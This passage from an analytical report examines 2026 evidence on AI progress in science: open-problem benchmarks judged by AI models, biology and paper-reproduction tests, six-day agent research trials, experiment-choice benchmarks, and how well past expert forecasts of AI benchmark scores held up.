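The most capable systems on the list were not publicly available. OpenAI describes its Navier–Stokes model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. According to 吕, the company had said by late September that this model had solved over 100 long-standing problems. Benchmarks of public models will lag behind such results.

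### OpenProblemBench

*OpenProblemBench* gives every model the same 82 problems, 46 from mathematics and 36 from theoretical physics, so the number of problems attempted is known. Each model had up to 12 hours per problem, could run programs but not search the web, and submitted one final answer.

Because the problems had no answer key, four AI models judged the submissions independently. Each judge listed what a solution had to establish, then checked the assumptions, the decisive steps and any supporting calculations. Judges were not allowed to fill gaps in an argument. A submission counted as solved only if it met every requirement. Otherwise the judge could rate it as trivial, nontrivial or breakthrough progress, where a breakthrough removes a central obstacle without solving the problem.

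The table shows how many of the 82 problems each judge considered solved, for four of the seven models.

| Judge | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.8-Max | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 9 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Astra's solve rate of 14.0% averages the four judges' verdicts (46 of 328 judgments). GPT-5.6 Sol rated OpenAI's models higher than any other judge did and the other two models lower. It may favor arguments like its own, or it may be better at finding errors and OpenAI's models may make fewer. Without its judgments, Astra's rate falls only to 12.6%.

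Wrongly accepted proofs matter more when scores are this low. If judges accept every correct solution and also 5% of the incorrect ones, a measured rate of 14% corresponds to a true rate of about 9.5%. That is close to the 9.8% of problems (eight) on which all four judges accepted Astra's solution. Even unanimous judges can all make the same mistake, and the benchmark's builders say human experts still need to review the results.

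One of the eight problems concerns networks in which every point has the same even number of connections, d. The task is to count the ways of giving each connection a direction so that as many lead into each point as out of it. A formula going back to the chemist Linus Pauling estimates the logarithm of this count, divided by the number of points. The open question was whether the formula's error vanishes as d grows, however large the network is. Qwen3.8-Max proved this only for networks that are not too large compared with d. Kimi K3 reduced the question for a special family of networks to an estimate it could not prove. Astra found a bound on the error, of order (log d / d)^(1/3), that does not depend on the size of the network.

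### From 98% to 14%

The same model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 98% of TheoPhysEval's closed-ended physics problems. Two differences between the tests explain part of the gap. Astra could not search the web in OpenProblemBench, and its TheoPhysEval score was 92% without web search. OpenProblemBench also includes mathematics problems, which are much harder. By Qwen3.8-Max's count, Astra solved 8 of the 36 physics problems (22%) and 1 of the 46 mathematics problems (2%). The builders attribute this difference partly to their preference for solutions that are easy to check. In mathematics, this favored broad, old conjectures, including Goldbach's, while many of the physics problems require extending a particular construction.

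The fairest comparison is therefore between 92% and 22%. If the two sets of physics problems have the same difficulty spread and require the same ability, the difficulty-spread model equates this gap to about 12 months of progress for a narrow spread and 27 months for a wide one, at one doubling every four months. Both assumptions are doubtful, since TheoPhysEval problems require a number and OpenProblemBench problems usually require a proof. But the gap alone does not suggest that open problems of this kind are many years out of reach.

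Astra's partial results are harder to interpret. The judges rated 68% of its submissions as nontrivial progress but gave the breakthrough rating in only 7 of 328 reviews, so few of the unsolved problems looked close to being solved.

### Other benchmarks of open problems

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems uses programs instead of judges to check solutions, so a persuasive but incomplete argument earns no credit. This excludes most questions that need a written proof. In May 2026 Epoch AI said that open problems might not suit a simple accuracy score, and that each one would instead be a valuable case study. The collection is therefore better for documenting individual successes than for showing how steeply a success rate rises.

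Two larger collections check answers in other ways. HorizonMath has 113 problems, most of them unsolved, whose answers are formulas or objects that a computer can test. UQ takes 500 unanswered questions from online communities, screens proposed answers automatically, and then relies on community members to verify them.

### Whether 14% is the start of a steep rise

For a starting score of 14%, the difficulty-spread model predicts a score of 85% after a year if the problems are close in difficulty and 45% if they differ widely. The problems in OpenProblemBench differ very widely in difficulty. They include Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, and a problem from work first posted in 2025.

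A score above about 60% in autumn 2027 would support the expectation of a steep rise. A score below 30% would be strong evidence against it, since even the wide case predicts 45% and chance alone would rarely produce so large a shortfall on 82 problems. A score between these figures would need to be broken down by subject. For example, if models solved 80% of the physics problems and 10% of the mathematical ones, the overall score would be about 41%, which would look like moderate progress in both subjects despite a steep rise in physics and almost none in mathematics.

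Later models may have had access to published solutions, so evaluators making such a comparison should report separately on problems that are still open in the literature. They should also rerun GPT-6 Astra with the same judges and have experts check a sample of both models' solutions. Nobody knows the highest attainable score. For example, one of the problems concerns the foundations of set theory, where some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms.

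OpenAI could get the first result without waiting a year by running its Navier–Stokes model on the same 82 problems. The score would show how much of the gap between its public and internal successes comes from a better model and how much from choosing which problems to attempt and spending more on them.

### The Fields medallists' letter

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published a declaration against using open problems as a benchmark for AI. One of them, Tao, posted the full text online in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They argue that AI companies' push to solve major problems as a benchmark harms mathematics, because solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. They do not dispute that AI can solve such problems.

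The signatories argue that when people solved a famous problem, the solution was a reliable sign of new ideas, which others then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. They say a company that aims only for the solution can get it without the new ideas or the work that follows from them. They also complain that rushed announcements leave no time to write up the methods properly or credit earlier work. More than 7,200 people had signed by September 16.

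In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) defends the concern on practical grounds, arguing that correct answers can't replace understanding because people who lack it don't know which questions to ask.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who gets early access to some of OpenAI's models but is not paid, agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but declined to sign the letter. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) objects that many mathematicians care most about solving problems and value understanding as a means to that end. Others thought the signatories should have examined their own community. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, argues that the mathematical community's goals are also misaligned with understanding. M. Levent Doğan, in a reply published in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment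 of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), points out that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they produce.

In the other reply, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind suggests that if AI solves celebrated problems easily, we will have learned that they were never especially difficult for machines. This is a fair point about difficulty and a reason not to rank AI systems by the fame of the problems they solve, but it doesn't address the complaint about understanding.

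吕 reports that OpenAI responded by setting up an independent group of nine mathematicians to advise it on the importance of results, how to release them, and academic standards.

Both sides could cite later events. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. For the Riemann hypothesis, Torres notes that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it will take years to extract the ideas from 17 million lines of code. A benchmark would count both problems simply as "solved".

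## Tests in biology and chemistry and on whole research projects

A mathematician or theoretical physicist can often work out an answer from what is already written down. Biologists and chemists also need data and experiments, and researchers in every field have to decide which study to do and when the evidence is good enough. AI scores on tests of this work have risen fast on some tasks, mainly those where an agent can measure its own progress, and remain low on others.

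### Questions in biology and chemistry

LAB-Bench (2024) was a multiple-choice test of practical biology. It covered reading figures, finding errors in laboratory protocols, handling DNA sequences and planning molecular cloning, which means inserting a piece of DNA into an organism that copies it. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports that within two years models had nearly saturated parts of the test and had passed the human experts on the cloning questions. It describes the rise on cloning as steady, so this is not a clear case of a sudden rise.

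LABBench2, the harder successor to LAB-Bench, has more than 1,900 tasks, and the same models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on it. Part of that drop comes from removing the answer options. A model that can answer half the questions would lose 12.5 points because it could no longer get some of the others right by guessing from four options. Most of the remaining drop comes from having to find the material. In one set of questions, models received the relevant figure as an image, the whole paper containing it, or only the question. Scores fell at each step, although models read figures well when they had them. Models did worst on questions that required looking up a particular record in a specialist database.

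These results are already old. The models that Laurent and colleagues tested, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, date from late 2025.

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides questions in physics, chemistry and biology into two tracks. The Olympiad track has problems at the level of international student competitions. The Research track has open-ended problems like those a PhD scientist meets within a larger project. In December 2025, OpenAI, which built the benchmark, reported first scores for GPT-5.2 of 77% on Olympiad and 25% on Research.

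Two more recent OpenAI tests cover only the life sciences. GeneBench-Pro tests biological data analysis. OpenAI generates the data itself and so knows the right answers, which removes one common source of errors in answer keys. *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* reports scores of 28.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% for its Pro mode, and calls this a sharp increase since work on the first version began. *LifeSciBench* has about 750 tasks, each with a scoring guide written by an expert. The best of five models, OpenAI's specialized GPT-Rosalind, passed 36.1% of the tasks, and 171 tasks were not passed by any model.

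| Test | Reported | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience, Olympiad | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 77% |
| FrontierScience, Research | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 25% |
| GeneBench-Pro | June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Pro mode | 31.5% |
| LifeSciBench | 2026 | GPT-Rosalind | 36.1% |

It is too early to say whether the three lower scores are the start of a steep rise. Assuming ability doubles every four months, the difficulty-spread model predicts that a score of 28.7% will rise to 90% in about 10 months if the problems are close in difficulty and in about 23 months if they differ widely. By the middle of 2027, GeneBench-Pro scores should therefore show which case applies.

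The low scores from late 2025 don't show that biology lags behind mathematics either. In February 2026, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro solved at most two of First Proof's ten questions (20%), similar to GPT-5.2's 25% on FrontierScience Research. GeneBench-Pro is better evidence of a gap, because GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 87.5% on the repaired CritPt physics challenges. But nobody has measured the difficulty of the two tests on a common scale, and CritPt looked just as hard before physicists repaired it.

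None of these tests includes work at the laboratory bench. Laurent and colleagues check cloning plans with a program that simulates the procedure. They say their benchmark leaves out, among other things, hands-on execution, ambiguous goals and weeks of trial and error. A plan that works in simulation can still fail because of a contaminated sample or an unsteady hand. Benchmark scores can't replace a controlled trial that compares how many experiments work for people with AI help and for people without it.

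### Reproducing published results

Reproducing a published study is closer to real research than answering a question, since the agent has to build the experiment, run it and show that the result is sound. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 20 machine-learning papers. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 93 papers from 12 areas, including antennas, photonics, chemistry, materials science, biology and robotics. Every task is a computation, often a simulation of a physical device.

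Each task has four stages:

1. The agent receives the paper, a description of the result to reproduce, and the specialist software for that field.
2. It builds a model, runs it, analyzes the output and submits a package of code. The time limits range from 4 to 72 hours, with a median of 7.
3. The evaluators delete everything the agent's runs produced and run the package again from scratch, without internet access.
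4. They score only the evidence that this second run produces, using criteria the agent has not seen.

A typical task has 38 criteria. If criterion i has weight wᵢ and the submission earns a share sᵢ of the credit for it, the score is

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ,

where the weights add up to one. A reproduction counts as full only if R is above 0.9.

One of the public tasks concerns light resonances in a layered grating. Some criteria check that the simulated grating has the right six layers (modeling). Others check that the second run produces the simulations and their raw output (execution). A third group checks that the simulated power adds up and that the result stays the same in a finer calculation (validation). The table shows the average scores by stage for five of the ten systems.

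| Model | Modeling | Execution | Validation | Overall partial credit | Full reproductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 69% | 53% | 59% | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 71% | 70% | 51% | 58% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70% | 71% | 45% | 55% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 62% | 61% | 42% | 49% | 8% |
| HY3 | 37% | 41% | 20% | 28% | 2% |

GPT-6 Astra earned well over half of the available credit but fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 results. Good work in the early stages often did not lead to a full reproduction. Across all ten systems, 304 attempts earned at least 80% on both modeling and execution, but only 53 of those were full reproductions. On one task, Astra's simulation of a device that couples light into a chip ran properly but did not support the paper's claim, so it got full credit for execution and 42% for validation.

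This is a slightly milder form of the chain-of-steps effect, because a submission can miss a few criteria and still pass. Suppose a task has 38 equally weighted criteria and the agent meets each one independently with the same probability. The agent's chance of a full reproduction is 4% if that probability is 80%, 46% if it is 90%, and 88% if it is 95%. The rate of full reproductions could therefore climb steeply once partial credit passes 80%, even if agents improve at a constant pace.

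At Astra's average of 59%, the same formula gives less than one chance in 100,000 of a full reproduction. Astra's actual rate is 14% because the tasks differ so much. The average partial score across all ten systems was 84% in computational materials science and 34% on radio-frequency filters. The ten systems' 80 full reproductions all fell on just 22 tasks, and 71 tasks had none. Such a wide spread makes the full-reproduction rate rise more slowly. Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by only four tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

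The grading may also be unreliable. An expert completed every task before it entered the benchmark, so the tasks are possible. But GPT-5.6 Sol judged the criteria that require interpretation, and a few mistakes can change whether a submission clears the 90% bar. If a grader wrongly rejected 5% of criteria at random, a flawless submission would miss the bar 12% of the time; if it rejected 10%, the submission would miss 54% of the time. Given what physicists found in CritPt, specialists should check a sample of the rejected work before anyone treats 14% as the true rate. Grading errors of that size would not explain most of the failures, though, because partial credit was also low on most tasks.

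### Six days on an unpublished question

An agent reproducing a paper knows what result to look for. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without that help in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an agent the central question from each of two AI papers that were not yet public. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as if they were reviewing it for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

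One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables is given new data unlike the data it is suited to. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors for experiments and full web access, and could ask AI reviewers to comment on its drafts.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One author, David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand".

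The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and reviewed the literature well, and their first hypotheses resembled those the human authors had started with. But they tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them when they got no positive results. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Neither agent spent even half of its budget for model use. When AI reviewers criticized the design of a study, the agents added caveats to the text but didn't change the design.

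Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures. This makes it less likely that the first agent's software caused them.

Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and two failures rule out little except highly reliable success. Before the runs, the median estimate among twelve collaborators was a 30% chance that an agent would produce a paper deserving at least a weak acceptance. If that estimate were right, both runs would fail 49% of the time. Even with a true success rate of 50%, both would fail 25% of the time.

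The logs are more informative than the count because they show how the agents failed, and that they failed in similar ways on unrelated questions. The same collaborators had mostly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, but the agents did not. The logs are therefore fairly good evidence that this generation of models was weaker at judgment than at engineering, but poor evidence of how often that weakness would cause a project to fail.

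The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate, and they doubt that agents' success on easily checked tasks will lead to explosive progress. Bias probably did not decide the outcome, because the agents' own AI reviewer, which had no stake in it, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the same objections. But that reviewer was never given a good paper, so it is impossible to tell whether it recognizes quality or rejects everything.

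It matters more that nobody gave a human team the same six days. The original authors had worked on these questions for months, and some competent researchers would also have produced a rejected paper in six days.

AI-written papers have passed blind peer review. In 2025, one of three manuscripts by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold of a conference workshop. Such results can mislead, because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes, and because reviewers are inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues recount that NeurIPS twice had two committees judge the same papers, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review.

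### Where agents beat experts

The results look very different when the agent has a score to improve. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments in AI research. It has eight new tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test proposes an experiment in words, and a second AI agent writes the code, runs it on a single processor and reports the result. The model then decides what to try next, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours of processor time or five days have passed. Because every run uses the same coding agent, differences in results should come mostly from the choice of experiments.

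Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task. The benchmark compares each model with the best human attempt at each of the eight tasks, so "the best of 24" means the best of about three people per task.

The multiplier compares how much processor time a human expert and the model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost an average of $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

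Whether this ability rose suddenly depends on how one measures it. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that, a clear break in the trend. But when Jaffe and Sherburn ignored processor time and compared only the final scores from the same models, tasks and runs, they found a doubling every 14.6 months with no significant break.

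Suppose, for example, that an expert reaches half of the final score after 2 hours, 80% after 8 hours and the full score after 40. A model that ends at half the expert's score has a multiplier of 2/40, or 0.05. One that ends at 80% has a multiplier of 0.2, and one that matches the expert has a multiplier of 1. The first improvement raises the final score by 60% and the multiplier fourfold. The second raises the score by 25% and the multiplier fivefold. As models approach the flat part of the expert's curve, small gains in score produce large increases in the multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn compare older models with GPT-4 and newer ones with a recent Claude model and then link the results, which may reduce this effect. It is unclear how much of the break would remain without it.

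Researchers limited by computing power do benefit from the savings. But forecasters would conclude that research skill had begun to grow almost five times as fast if they saw only the multiplier, and that nothing had changed if they saw only the final scores.

The models won mainly by combining and adjusting known methods. Fable 5.0 labeled 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with an invented component, but it found none among the human submissions either, so this doesn't separate the models from the experts. The best people were still better at judging whether a result was significant. They measured early on how much scores varied from run to run and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

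Agents have also succeeded under these conditions outside AI research. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 beat the experts' programs on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks. Agents had up to 12 hours to improve a working program, which was then scored on hidden tests.

Judgment about evidence may also improve abruptly. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes an experiment in which agents used a heat-flow simulator that could be wrong in undisclosed ways, such as ignoring heat escaping through the sides of the sample. When the simulator left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. The Claude 5.5 models recovered only at their highest reasoning setting, and older models did not recover at all. This is one type of task, and Astra's 53% on validation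 in PaperBenchX is a reason not to read too much into the result.

### Predicting results

Scientists choose experiments partly by guessing the results. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can make such predictions for whole fields. Its test, CUSP, uses 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026 in eight disciplines. For each advance, models may have to say whether it will happen by a certain date, which of four approaches will achieve it, how they would achieve it themselves, and when it will appear.

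GPT-5.4, the newest of the six models, chose the right approach 79% of the time on advances made after its training data ended. It correctly predicted whether an advance would happen only 49% of the time, less than the 57% it would have scored by always answering no. Accuracy at choosing the approach ranged from 43% for the weakest model to 79% for the strongest, but no model exceeded 53% at predicting whether an advance would happen.

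Taken at face value, this counts against the strong form of the threshold claim, since a large gain in one scientific skill brought no improvement in a closely related one. However, the yes-or-no questions may not measure forecasting very well. GPT-5.4 scored only about 50% even on advances from before its training data ended, some of which it had probably read about. If a model can't answer such questions about the past, its failure on questions about the future is weak evidence about its foresight in particular. The false claims are also close variations of the true ones. In one pair, a new kind of opioid either does or does not strengthen pain relief in mice, and a reasonable forecaster could be unsure which is true.

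The models also predicted advances later than they happened, GPT-5.4 by an average of 9.5 months. Part of this error arises because Wu, Lu and colleagues included only advances that had appeared by March 2026. Similar advances that arrive later, for example in 2028, are missing from the sample, so even a well-calibrated forecaster would seem too pessimistic.

Models do better at predicting the result of the next experiment in a series they can see. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the description of an experiment from TasteVal, along with the earlier experiments in the same run and their scores, and asked them to predict the new score. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess that the score will not change and the limit set by random variation. Progress has been gradual, and on the current trend models would close 90% of the gap around October 2030.

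A test of research taste is consistent with TheoPhysEval's discussion of why agents have not made breakthroughs in physics. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write proposals from the literature up to 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Taste is hard to score, though, because experts disagree about it. Anthropic built another test from which proposal experienced AI safety researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs, and estimates that human researchers agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time. Both tests reward agreement with people, so a model with better judgment than theirs could lose points.

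### What separates the domains

The uneven results have three common explanations. AI may improve fastest where it can check its work quickly, where practice takes few resources, or where tasks are short. Comparing different models on different tests can't distinguish between these explanations, but two models were each used in a pair of tests with very different outcomes.

| Model | Test | Result | What the agent could check as it worked | Time limit |
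|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | TheoPhysEval | 98% solved | its own calculations | 8 hours for most problems |
| GPT-6 Astra | PaperBenchX | 14% fully reproduced | simulator output and the paper's own figures | 4 to 72 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | TasteVal | 0.84 times the efficiency of the best experts | a score for each submission | 5 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Shadow evaluations | both papers rejected | comments from AI reviewers | 6 days |

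In the second pair, which is more useful, the same model came close to the best experts when the task was to improve a score, but produced two papers well below conference standard when the task didn't specify what would count as an answer. Neither a difference between models nor the time limit can explain this.

**Speed of checking** has the best support if it means how quickly the agent can check results while it works. How quickly evaluators can grade the final result seems to matter much less. A program grades GeneBench-Pro immediately, yet the best score was 31.5%. Referees had to read the First Proof solutions line by line, yet the best system solved nine of ten problems in October.

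Only one experiment changed the feedback and kept nearly everything else the same. On four of the TasteVal tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores and the scoring method from the models. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Both drops were large, at more than half, but with only four tasks neither was statistically significant. The human experts always had scores, and might have lost just as much without them.

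**Length of task** also has some support. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gave human experts and AI agents the same seven machine-learning problems with different amounts of time. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. Every problem came with a way to measure progress, so the availability of feedback did not vary with the time limit.

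By 2026, agents could keep improving for much longer on problems of this kind. In TasteVal, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still improved after 30 hours of processor time, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Task length may still explain part of the difference in the second pair. The time limits were almost the same, but the shadow evaluations involved months of human work, compared with a few days for the other test in the pair.

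The difficulty of practicing is the most plausible explanation for slow progress in laboratory science, but it has the least data behind it. An agent in training can attempt a calculation thousands of times and learn from the successes, but it can't grow cell cultures that quickly. The differences between areas in PaperBenchX fit this explanation loosely. Systems did best in materials science, where researchers use open-source programs such as Quantum ESPRESSO, and worst on radio-frequency filters, which rely on expensive commercial software. Open-source programs are cheaper for developers to practice with, and the web has more examples of them. But these are only the two extremes of twelve areas, and filters may be harder to reconstruct from a paper.

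The kind of work seems to matter at least as much as the subject, so the data do not support a simple ranking of sciences with mathematics first and biology last. Within PaperBenchX, the same systems' scores under the same rules differed by 50 points between two areas of computational engineering and materials science. In biology, models read figures well when given them but did poorly when they had to look up a particular record in a database.

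A better test would combine the two designs that used Opus 4.8. Researchers could take several unpublished questions, give agents and human teams the same six days, and provide half of each group with a reliable score of their progress. If the agents fell behind the human teams only without the score, the lack of feedback would be the obstacle. If they fell behind either way, the length of the project or the quality of their ideas would be a more likely cause.

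## Expert forecasts and when scientists changed their minds

Benchmark results show what AI systems could do at a given date, but not whether experts expected it. People misremember their past expectations, so the best evidence is forecasts they wrote down in advance, with numbers and dates.

### Forecasts of competition mathematics

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a forecasting contest on four AI benchmarks. Between 60 and 70 people on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score on each benchmark on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025, with a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark. One of the four was MATH, where the best score was then 6.9%. At least one person had told Steinhardt's group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

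The forecasters expected the MATH record to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The forecasters did better on the other two benchmarks. They slightly underestimated progress in video recognition and overestimated how well image classifiers would resist pictures altered to fool them (70.4% predicted, 66.6% achieved).

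Hypermind limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may have made some intervals too narrow. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave roughly a 75% chance that the best MATH score would still be below 50.3% in 2026.

The 2022 forecast missed by so much partly because of luck. Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the forecasts came due. If Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The 2023 forecast is a fairer test, and it was also far too low: forecasters predicted 21%, and the result was 69.6%.

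In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored the forecasts he had registered a year earlier, in July 2022. He slightly overestimated performance on MATH (the result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast) and underestimated performance on MMLU (66th percentile). AI experts in a separate tournament also seemed to be doing fairly well. Steinhardt had earlier thought, based on hallway conversations, that experts were worse than the contest's forecasters. He suspects that experts do better when they have to write down probabilities and have a small incentive to get them right, although those who volunteer may already be better forecasters.

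Some of the public's surprise came from secrecy. One participant in the contest skipped the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before OpenAI published it.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on existential risk with 169 domain experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records on general questions. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened on four AI questions.

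| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes in the table clearly aren't independent, because faster progress in language models makes all of them more likely. They are therefore closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen.

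The same participants were too optimistic about other technologies. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. So a general tendency to expect slow technological change can't explain why they underestimated AI.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that continued the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. The no-change rule did well because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. It would have failed badly on MATH, so its success here is not a reason to predict no change for AI.

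### Forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024, forecasters had seen several benchmarks go from low scores to high ones. The AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress to the public, surveyed 421 people about their predictions for 2025. During the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised some of the starting scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median predictions with the results.

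| Benchmark | Best score at first | Best score after o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

This is a much better record than in 2022. Two medians were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The forecasters' uncertainty was also about right. Among those who gave 80% intervals, an average of 81% had an interval that contained the result, with a range of 70% to 87% across the five benchmarks.

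The overestimate on SWE-bench Verified matters most for the threshold claim because some respondents based their forecasts on something very like the claim's weak form. They predicted a score near 90%, arguing that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the S-curve. The score rose only nine points from o3's level. Faulty questions probably explain only part of the shortfall. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5–10% of the questions are faulty, and it found that models had together solved 87% of all the questions at least once.

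The article's author made a similar overestimate for FrontierMath. The author had expected the score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of 2025 and had thought 75% a reasonable guess, because about three quarters of the problems were at graduate level or below. The author now thinks this forecast put too much weight on o3's sudden rise and on the difficulty labels. Models did pass both figures, but not until the following year.

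The respondents were not typical scientists. Most were fairly new to AI, and half expected machines that could do every human task better and more cheaply by 2030. That half was no more accurate about benchmarks than the rest.

### Forecasts for 2026

*Introducing LEAP* describes a Forecasting Research Institute panel that repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years. In a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, the institute asked them to forecast the longest task that a model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, on METR's time-horizon measure. The best figure at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

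The forecast rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months is 1.2 doublings, or roughly one every seven months. That is almost exactly METR's long-run average, but time horizons had been doubling much faster since 2024. At one doubling every four months, the forecast would have been about 6.4 hours.

By September, the experts' median was probably too low. GPT-6 Astra had a 50% horizon of about 40 hours that month. In April, the best 80% horizon was about an eighth of Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, and the same ratio would give Astra an 80% horizon of about 5 hours. If that estimate is right, the 80% horizon could reach 8 hours around the turn of the year. The median expert had expected this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. The comparison is rough because METR changed part of its task set during the year.

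Cotra, who forecasts AI progress professionally, made a similar mistake with the 50% horizon. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, and gave a 20th percentile of about 15 hours. By early March she considered the forecast too conservative. In January she had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She reviewed that prediction in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), about five months before the end of the year, and at first thought it had clearly failed, but found it more ambiguous on a closer look.

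People who expected very fast progress have instead overestimated it. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within a few years. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates that progress has been 70–90% as fast as the scenario predicted, so 12 months of predicted progress has taken about 13 to 17 months. The project also helped to organize a new survey, announced in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The survey covers all of 2026, so nobody can score it fully yet.

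### Straight lines and missing abilities

People could have underestimated AI because they extrapolated linearly from low scores, or because they thought the task needed abilities that models lacked. The forecasts and the reasons people gave for them allow a partial test of both explanations.

The Hypermind forecasters did not draw a straight line on MATH. Their predictions for the four years were 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52%, so they expected progress to accelerate. The log-odds of a score s,

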